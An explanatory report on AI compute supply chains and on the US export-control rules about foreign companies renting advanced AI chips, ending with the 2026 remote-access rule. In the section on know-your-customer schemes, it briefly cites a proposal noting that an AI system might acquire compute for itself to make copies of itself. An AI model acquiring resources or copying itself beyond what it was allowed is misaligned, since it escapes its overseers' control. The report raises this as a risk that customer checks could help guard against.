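# Supply-chain disclosure and subcontracting rules for AI compute providers

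## Who stands between an AI chip and the person using a model?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and also the chips that supply it. Several companies usually stand between the maker of a chip and the person typing a question into a chatbot. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Those cloud companies may in turn rent the building, or even the chips.

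Supply-chain disclosure rules for compute require a company in this chain to find out or disclose who else is in it. These duties are spread across export controls, financial supervision, data protection, cybersecurity law and the newer laws on AI developers. Their drafters had different concerns, so the duties cover different parts of the chain.

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, many chips work together, often for weeks, using data to adjust the numbers that make up a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development, which includes training. The same chips can be used for either training or inference. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, describes its capacity as "fungible" between the two in its *2025 Annual Report*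 and says that customers can move it from one to the other as their needs change. A chip rental contract therefore may not show whether the customer will train a model or run one.

### From the chip to the user

The chip designer, most often Nvidia, is at the top of the chain and depends on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company to make its chips. The designer controls what the chips can do and who gets them first. It knows its buyers and may also have a fair idea of who their customers are, even if it doesn't publish the names. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes this company to be OpenAI, which is very likely right, since OpenAI describes itself in those words.

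Server makers build the chips into working machines, and distributors resell the machines. The independent researcher Lockwood writes that CoreWeave buys its clusters from companies like Dell. In 2025, CoreWeave made 60% of its purchases from three suppliers. A server maker or distributor knows who ordered the equipment and where to ship it. If a distributor handles the sale, the chip designer may know only the distributor.

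The equipment then goes into a data center, where the landlord controls the site, the cooling and some or all of the power supply. The landlord knows its tenant but has no ordinary commercial reason to know the tenant's customers. The tenant depends considerably on the landlord. CoreWeave, for example, tells investors that it does not control the operation of the third-party facilities it uses, and that in a power outage it could have to wait for the landlord and the utility to restore supply.

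The operator installs the machines, watches for faults and can cut a customer off. It often but not always owns the chips. Operators see far more than landlords do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that providers hold, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. It is harder to say how much one can infer from such data.

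Two kinds of company sell this capacity to others. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are large general-purpose clouds. Neoclouds are smaller, newer clouds that specialize in AI computing on GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of chip Nvidia sells for this purpose. The largest neocloud is CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. The two kinds compete, but several hyperscalers are also CoreWeave's customers.

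Both commonly sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents basic computing resources and runs software of its choice on them, rather than paying for access to a ready-made model. Heim and colleagues exclude sellers of ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, which is a company that gives others access to processing power. Like theirs, the definition used here does not depend on who owns the chips or the building.

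How well an IaaS provider knows its customer depends on the type of sale. CoreWeave's committed contracts run for about five years on average, and a provider will know who the customer is before signing one. CoreWeave also sells pay-as-you-go capacity. For those sales, a provider with no legal duty to ask for more could in principle require only an account and a means of payment.

A reseller sells access to computing capacity that it obtains from another provider. That provider's customer is the reseller, and the provider may not know who the reseller's own customers are unless the reseller names them. A subcontractor performs part of a service for a provider and has no direct contract with the provider's customer. Both terms can apply to the same deal. If cloud company A rents chips from B and sells the capacity to C, then B sees A as a reseller, while C (if it knows about B at all) sees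 B as A's subcontractor. The distinction matters because export rules mostly concern a company's customers, while outsourcing rules concern its suppliers.

The AI developer controls the model and knows which cloud it pays, but it may not know who owns the building that houses the machines. It also may not run every copy of its model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's or Anthropic's models and sell access to them through their own interfaces. Epoch AI notes that the developer may then lack operational control over the machines and be unable to switch them to research. Epoch AI's high estimate for the compute used to run Microsoft-hosted OpenAI models is about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. It also estimates that Claude's use on other companies' platforms amounted to roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total compute in 2025.

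The final user, a person or a business, knows the brand on the screen. Beyond that, the user knows only what the supplier chooses to disclose or must disclose by law.

### Two real chains

The best-documented case is the data center in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Crusoe, a data center developer, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site, according to a press report quoted by the commentator M.G. Siegler. TechSpot put Oracle's order of Nvidia chips for it at about $40 billion. Hemmadi (2025), in *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI’s biggest data centre*, described the rest of the arrangement as reported at the time, with Oracle renting the data center from Crusoe and OpenAI buying the processing.

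Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the site held the equivalent of about a million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip). Epoch AI worked from satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements, an air permit application and a state filing on building work. It had no official record of who supplies compute to whom.

The second chain is longer, and the evidence for it is weaker. Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025) reported that CoreWeave would supply capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would sell it to OpenAI along with some of Google's own. The sources were anonymous, and all three companies declined to comment. If the account is right, Google was acting as a reseller, so resellers include some of the largest cloud providers as well as small brokers. CoreWeave also had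 a direct five-year contract with OpenAI worth $11.9 billion. OpenAI would therefore get CoreWeave capacity both directly and through Google, and anyone who counted only the direct sales would underestimate OpenAI's use of CoreWeave.

Ownership figures have a similar gap. The totals for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* exclude the computing power that Chinese companies rent from clouds abroad.

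### Four things a law can demand

Governments have long used private companies to monitor their customers. Airlines check passengers' identities and keep records on them, and banks do much the same with account holders. For compute, the law can impose four duties, and a company may owe one without owing the rest.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a provider to establish who a customer is, who owns it and, in some schemes, what it does with the service. Banks developed the practice. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending it to compute.

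The first aim was export control. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but companies there could still rent capacity in data centers elsewhere, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. A seller cannot recall a chip after shipping it, but a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time if it knows which customer to cut off. The second aim was safety. The most capable models have needed enormous amounts of compute, so a government could use a list of the heaviest users to identify which developers it should talk to. In a footnote, Egan and Heim also mention that an AI system might acquire compute for itself, for instance to make copies. Checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity would provide some protection against that.

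It is difficult to decide how far a provider should look, because it can check a reseller's papers thoroughly and still learn nothing about the reseller's clients. A rule has *look-through* if it reaches past the direct contracting party to that party's customers, owners or subcontractors.

**A duty to identify suppliers** is usually meant to improve resilience. Financial supervisors want to know which suppliers a bank's systems depend on, and whether many banks unknowingly depend on the same one. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, requires banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The duty also serves security, because a break-in at a supplier can spread to everyone it serves. CoreWeave says it reviews the security of the data centers it leases but cannot ensure that their measures will stop an attack. A bank several contracts away from a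 data center is in an even weaker position, and may not know the data center exists.

**Some rules require a company to give notice to a contracting party.** The remote-access rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, includes such a duty alongside its customer checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a company shipping covered chips without a license must tell the recipient that a later switch to a restricted use will need BIS authorization. This presumably appeals to regulators because the warning goes with the chips to companies they may never deal with directly, and because those companies can hardly claim ignorance afterwards. But the notice informs only the party who receives it, and the government need not see it.

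**Report to an authority.** Heim and colleagues distinguish reporting from record keeping. A provider that keeps records holds the information itself and hands it over when, say, a court warrant requires it. A provider with a reporting duty sends the information unprompted, for instance when a customer starts a very large training run. They justify involving providers on AI safety grounds, arguing that governments otherwise rely heavily on developers' accounts of themselves and that developers have growing reasons to mislead. Governments could compare those accounts with a cloud company's figures. Heim and colleagues concede that reporting could compromise customer confidentiality and invite government overreach, so they would limit it to the few corporate customers with very large workloads. That would spare ordinary customers, but it makes the choice of threshold very important.

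### An invented chain

A bank might answer its customers' questions with a chatbot from developer D that runs on cloud C. C is short of chips, so it rents some from GPU cloud N, whose machines are in a building owned by landlord L. N also sells spare capacity to reseller R, whose customer is a foreign AI laboratory.

If each party knows only the names on its own contracts, the picture looks like this:

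| Party | Has a contract with | Cannot name from its contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | D | C, N, L |
| Developer D | Bank, C | N, L |
| Cloud C | D, N | Bank, L |
| GPU cloud N | C, R, L | D, the bank, the foreign laboratory |
| Landlord L | N | Everyone who uses N's machines |
| Reseller R | N, the foreign laboratory | L, C |
| Foreign laboratory | R | N, L |

A legal duty cannot rest on what people learn informally, even though N's engineers may well know that D's model is on their machines. If the law requires N only to identify its customers, N complies by listing C and R. The foreign laboratory appears only if the duty has look-through, or if R has a duty of its own and passes on what it learns. A bank that must list its direct suppliers lists D. To identify L, the bank needs answers from D, C and N in turn, and it has a contract only with D.

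The bank's chatbot and the laboratory's training run may run on neighbouring racks in L's building. N is the only company with contracts on both branches, and those contracts name neither the bank nor the laboratory.

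## Why could companies rent chips they were barred from buying?

US export controls apply to goods, software, and "technology" (which here means technical know-how, such as manuals and instructions) that leave a country. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia, and the company sends it data and gets results back over the internet. From 2009, BIS took the view that providers of this service were not exporting anything, and it did not write a general rule on rented AI chips until November 2026. By then the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for four years, while Chinese companies rented such chips abroad.

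The restrictions come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A chip can therefore stay under US control long after it leaves the United States. Using that chip over a network, however, did not count as an export, reexport or transfer.

### The 2009 opinion

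In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, an older arrangement in which customers run programs on loosely linked machines in different places. The company said that its customers had to download some software, generally open source, and that it could not see what they ran. BIS answered in an advisory opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009).

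The central argument is that someone who provides computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the service falls outside the EAR. Anything the provider does send to the customer, such as a controlled program for connecting to the cloud or an unpublished manual on how to use it, is still an export subject to the EAR.

As a result, a provider did not have to ask customers their nationality and was not the exporter of whatever a customer computed. BIS reasoned that a customer who takes the results abroad benefits most from the export, which would normally make the customer responsible, but an "exporter" under the EAR has to be in the United States. This seems to leave no exporter at all, unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent.

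BIS made an exception for weapons. US persons need a license for any service, including cloud services, that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the service will assist such work, but a provider that could not see what its customers were running would rarely have had that awareness.

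The opinion also discusses License Exception APP, which let exporters ship some computers without a license, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or remotely. So a restriction on remote access already existed in 2009, as a condition attached to the hardware. BIS decided not to apply it to clouds in which work moves between many machines and nobody can tell which user is on which one. That reasoning does not obviously cover an AI company that rents a dedicated cluster for five years. The opinion's main argument does cover it, because that argument does not depend on how large or identifiable the machine is.

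BIS repeated the argument five years later in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which covered online stores where customers use a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS saw no export of software, since the foreign user only sends data to a US server and gets processed data back. As a result, some foreign governments could use restricted encryption software without a license, as long as it stayed on the server. DeButts (2014) counted this as the third such BIS opinion.

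An advisory opinion is a reply to one company about one set of facts, and BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations. Cloud companies nevertheless treated the position as settled. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the industry has relied on it for nearly twenty years. In the previous section's hypothetical chain, GPU cloud N could have rented to reseller R without asking whether R's client was Chinese.

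### Chips "for an entity" in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its main controls on advanced computing chips in October 2022 and amended them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). After the amendment, exporters needed a license to send these chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

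A Chinese company could no longer set up a subsidiary in Singapore to order the chips, because the test applies to the parent company. It was much less clear what happened if an independent Singaporean company ordered the chips and rented them all to the Chinese one. The rental was a service, and under the 2009 opinion it was not an export. But shipping the chips to Singapore was certainly an export, so the answer depended on whom that shipment was "for".

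A chip can be considered to be for the company that receives and runs it (the narrow reading) or for whoever will use its computing power (the broad reading). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS did not expressly include the delivery of computing as a service in the 2023 rule. BIS adopted a version of the broad reading in November 2026 and claimed that this reading had always applied.

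Lawyers describe the intervening period differently. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) takes the 2009 and 2014 opinions to mean that US export controls did not bar data centers from serving customers in restricted countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the matter "less settled" than direct sales. The narrow reading was reasonable at the time because BIS had long told cloud companies that they were not exporters, but it always carried some risk because neither opinion addressed the words "for an entity".

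Many companies acted on the narrow reading. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review, and new data centers there supplied computing power to China. Some of the chips probably went on to China, so the import figures overstate the rental business.

There is no official count of how much capacity Chinese companies rented, because cloud companies did not have to tell BIS where their customers came from. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses reports that suggest Chinese companies rented 670,000 H100-equivalents, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's Abilene site. IAPS calculates that this capacity would raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60%, which implies roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents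 from all other sources.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025. It replaced a list of restricted destinations with a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, but included exceptions for small orders and an approval scheme for data centers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarizes the rule's stated aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries and companies that accepted security measures have large clusters.

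The rule would have affected rentals in two ways. A big data center in Malaysia would have needed a license or an approval before its chips arrived, so BIS could have asked who would use them. The rule also included a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this control came with a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends US jurisdiction to things made abroad with US technology. A Chinese company that trained a very large model on rented chips in Malaysia might then have needed a US license to take the model home.

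None of this happened. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that same month that it would rescind it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule eighteen months later and states that BIS never enforced it. In the House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, complained that the Trump administration had removed an imperfect rule without replacing it.

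Along with the May 2025 announcement, BIS issued a policy statement on the use of advanced chips to train AI models. BIS warned that an exporter might need a license to supply a foreign cloud company if the exporter knew that the cloud company would train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A US person who helped with the training might also need a license, as might a cloud company that put chips it already had to such a use. This extended the 2009 exception for weapons work and shared its weakness, which was that it depended on what the supplier knew about the eventual use of a model that might not exist yet. A Chinese company could still rent chips to train a commercial chatbot.

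The administration then reopened direct sales in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best, to approved Chinese customers. The license conditions that BIS published in the Federal Register in January 2026 required buyers to have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. But a data center in Malaysia could buy more advanced chips without a license, so no such condition applied to it.

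Licensed sales did not replace renting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, is the rental business that US authorities have examined most publicly. It is an awkward example of renting, because investigators suspect that the chips themselves ended up in China.

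Megaspeed started in 2023 as a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business. By November 2025, it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, and had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Like other neoclouds, it leased out the computing capacity.

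Alibaba, through subsidiaries, lent Megaspeed money in June 2024 and was its largest customer, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* identifies the lender as Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. The loan went through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral.

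If these reports are right, the chips went from Nvidia to Megaspeed and its subsidiaries, and Alibaba used them over the internet. Apex could not have received the most advanced chips itself without a license, since its ultimate parent is in China. By lending to the buyer and then renting from it, Alibaba could get much of the practical benefit of owning the chips. The meaning of "for an entity" matters most in cases like this. Alibaba's share of the capacity also matters, because BIS's later reading covers a remote customer that uses more than half of a data center's compute, and the largest customer may use less than that.

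What Nvidia knew is in dispute. Nvidia listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner. In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Six months later Nvidia said that an internal review had found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

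The last of these statements is hard to reconcile with a Reuters account reposted in UA.News' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Reuters describes Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until August 2025, as a Chinese businesswoman and the company's controlling shareholder. Her nationality would not have settled the legal question, though, because the 2023 control depends on where a company and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters, and an individual has no headquarters.

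Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after June 2025, while Nvidia said it had cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for eight months, either from Nvidia itself or through third parties. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. It is unclear how that permission fits with a "no sell" listing. The permission may have covered earlier orders, or third parties may have supplied the later ones without Nvidia's involvement.

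The most serious allegation is that Megaspeed helped move around $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China by importing them and sending them on. Tom's Hardware attributes this to an investigation published in October 2025. Megaspeed denied it in December 2025, saying there was no evidence of illegal transfers and that it complied with all export rules.

The official record contains much less detail than the press coverage. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. BIS agents later inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case. Singapore's police opened their own investigation in December 2025 without specifying which laws were at issue. On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything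 covered by the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one.

BIS did not have to establish a violation to list the companies. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. It did not say which chips it meant or who was supposed to have received them. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake, said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised a legal challenge. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reported that the US and Singaporean investigations were both still open the day after the listing. The New York Times has also reported that US officials believe Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, a claim that Reuters could not verify and China calls groundless. Even if true, it would not affect whether renting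 chips to Alibaba was lawful.

Smuggling and renting are easy to confuse from the outside because both can involve a company in Southeast Asia that has a Chinese customer and buys far more chips than local demand would explain. A rental business is therefore very good cover for smuggling. An inspector can tell them apart by counting the chips at the data center or checking their location remotely. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors. That should help against smuggling, but it doesn't address renting, because rented chips are where they are supposed to be.

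A planned data center in Malaysia, known as A201, is a purer case of renting because the reported plan requires no smuggling. According to a Hindustan Times summary of a New York Times report, the site is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers, which an operator would run largely for the benefit of a large Chinese technology company. As most of the industry understood the law before November 2026, the operator could have bought the servers openly and told Nvidia who its customer was.

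### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on the problem separately. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. It would add "remote access" to the activities BIS may regulate, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and extend the licensing and penalty provisions to cover it. The bill would not ban any rental by itself, since BIS would still have to write the rules.

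Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the bill in the debate by saying, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

The House bill defines remote access broadly. It covers access by any foreign person, over any network connection, to any item under US export jurisdiction, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access may be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". The word "negligent" is presumably meant for providers who fail to notice who their customers are. They could then face civil penalties for carelessness, although the bill does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for criminal liability.

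At least one supporter seems to have been describing a different text. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill dealt with foreign persons of concern from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and he listed three examples of dangerous use: surveillance that undermines human rights; training AI models that enable weapons of mass destruction, automated cyberattacks or systems that evade human oversight; and access to tools for offensive cyber operations. None of this is in the bill printed in the Congressional Record. His description closely resembles the Senate version, S. 3519, which Senators David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons put forward.

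The two texts differ on almost every point of scope:

| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519), as described by IAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of sensitive goods, software and technology |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and persons of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
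| Services | Any network connection, including cloud services | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
| Risk | The Secretary of Commerce determines that there could be a serious risk | Gives examples, including surveillance and offensive cyber operations |

IAPS supports most of the Senate's limits but argues that the restriction to IaaS is a mistake. The bill borrows its definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which distinguishes IaaS from two other kinds of cloud service. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also manages the underlying systems, and the customer brings its own programs and data. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, such as a chatbot. The Senate bill would cover a Chinese company that trained a model on rented IaaS machines, but not one that trained the same model on the same chips through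 a managed platform.

This is a serious gap, and a provider could exploit it by changing the product it sells without changing the hardware. IAPS therefore proposes adding PaaS and explicitly mentioning managed services on which a customer can develop, train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. The proposal would still cover only items on the Commerce Control List.

The objection to going further is that the law would cover ordinary software. IAPS warns that too wide a definition would give the executive branch sweeping authority over low-risk services. The House bill appears to include software as a service (SaaS), which would let BIS decide which foreigners may use an American AI model, since typing a question into a chatbot is remote access to the model. The bill requires the Commerce Department to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules, but the committees cannot block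 them. In practice, the main limit is the Commerce Secretary's judgment of what counts as a serious risk.

Whether remote use counts as an export has already come up in a dispute over models. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter stating that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or transfer them to foreign nationals. The letter defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the country "in any manner". IAPS finds it unclear whether that includes letting a foreigner use a model whose weights stay on a US server. Under the reasoning of the 2014 opinion, it would not. Anthropic shut off access to the models, so it apparently read the letter as covering such use. IAPS argues that Congress could use the bill to set down what BIS may and may not control, so that the government relies less on powers designed for other purposes. It does not conclude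 that Congress should leave SaaS out.

Crowell & Moring expects significant disruption to the compliance systems that cloud companies built on the assumption that renting out computing power is not an export. It advises them to prepare for closer checks on foreign customers and more paperwork for each transaction. A broader definition would affect more customers, and under the House bill these could in principle include every foreign user of a US cloud.

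The Act had still not become law by November 18, 2026, two days after BIS released its own rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier lobbied for the Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed the extra authority. The scandal over Nvidia's connections to Megaspeed had strengthened support for chip restrictions in both parties, and lawmakers then began attaching such restrictions to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

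One of the attached measures, the AI Overwatch Act, contains language against remote access by Chinese AI companies to advanced chips in overseas data centers. McCormick, one of the four senators behind S. 3519, backed it. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, approved the measure on December 3, the last of the leaders who needed to do so, according to Eastland, who relied on anonymous sources. Lau and colleagues describe a draft of the measure that would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, while Eastland describes a ban on sales lasting at least 18 months. Both chambers still had to pass the final defense bill. H.R. 2683 and S. 3519 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it enacts one of them first.

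## What must chip sellers and foreign data centers now find out about their customers?

Without waiting for Congress, BIS put its remote-access rule into effect on November 19, 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. A company now needs a license to ship an AI chip to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

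A seller is unlikely to know who rents from its customer unless it asks, so the rule also specifies what the seller must ask and what happens if it gets no answer.

### The license requirement

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The same test applies to data centers in every foreign country. The National Law Review points out that the control doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because the chips in them haven't been exported. No license exceptions are available, and BIS decides license applications case by case. BIS can also notify a company in writing that a particular shipment needs a license.

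"Knowledge" again includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller with good reason to think that an operator in Johor is building a data center for a Chinese client cannot claim ignorance just because it never saw the contract.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the control by what restricted companies could do with this much computing power, such as training and running models that help with weapons development or cyber-espionage. The requirement does not distinguish training from inference. It depends on the amount of compute and on who gets it. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order.)

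### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

The threshold is access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold, with an aggregate TPP of 12,000,656.

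BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware. The National Law Review made these rough calculations:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
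| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

This threshold is low by industry standards. The Abilene site that serves OpenAI has more than a thousand times as much compute. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship 26,900,000 TPP to each customer every year without a license. Four racks of Nvidia's newer chips take up very little of a data center, so an operator could exceed the threshold with one mid-sized contract.

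TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how much hardware a customer can use at once, not for how long. As the threshold is worded, a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, but one that rents 700 for five years does not.

### Linked sites and separate customers

An operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one customer's chips among buildings that work together. The rule counts access across "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link between them is enough. A restricted company that can use 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia as a single pool has access to about 12.7 million TPP, compared with about 6.3 million at each site if the two are separate.

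Most large clouds connect their sites in some way, and it is unclear how close the connection must be. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve restricted companies from the rest. Separating them would make the amount easier to measure, but a customer with 758 H100s on its own cluster would still exceed the threshold.

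It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the TPP available to all its restricted customers. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from the same data center, each would have access to about 1.6 million TPP, and all ten together to about 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on this point and warns that operators will need a reliable way to measure TPP across their whole customer base. Katten recommends tracking it for each customer group. The rule refers to access for "companies", in the plural, which gives BIS some basis for combining customers' TPP. A cautious operator would probably use the combined total until BIS clarifies the point.

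### When the customer changes after delivery

A data center in Spain might buy 2,000 H100s for European customers without needing a license. If one customer leaves two years later and a Chinese company wants to use 900 of the chips, the owner or operator must first get a license. BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, even though no hardware moves.

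This duty applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including a company that bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export. WilmerHale notes that foreign data centers run by US companies are not exempt. Amazon or Microsoft would therefore need a license to provide this much compute to a Chinese company from a site in Singapore.

A change of ownership could have the same effect. If a Chinese group buys the Spanish data center's largest customer, that customer becomes a restricted company because its ultimate parent is now Chinese. The operator has to keep checking who owns its customers, since a check made at the start of a five-year contract may be out of date by the second year.

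The EAR normally do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up a small enough share of it. But a company cannot rely on this "de minimis" allowance for the covered chips if it has reason to know, at any point in the chain, of a restricted use.

### What the seller must ask

A note to section 744.24 explains how a seller can show that it lacked knowledge of a restricted use. BIS expects the seller to obtain "sufficient information" about the foreign data center's own know-your-customer checks and be able to hand it over. The checks must cover whether anyone in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data center's customers. BIS explains that companies might otherwise avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

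The question about ownership covers more than the license requirement seems to. Suppose a Singaporean company has no parent company but is controlled by a shareholder who lives in Shanghai. The data center must find out about the shareholder even though, as in Megaspeed's case, the shareholder does not obviously make the company restricted. According to Holland & Knight, the note appears to stretch "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that individuals in these countries own or control. If either reading is right, the Singaporean company is restricted.

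If the data center refuses to answer or does not know, that is a "red flag", and the seller is presumed to know of a restricted use unless it resolves the matter before shipping. A data center's ignorance can therefore prevent it from buying chips, whereas under the 2009 opinion a provider that could not see what its customers were doing had little to worry about.

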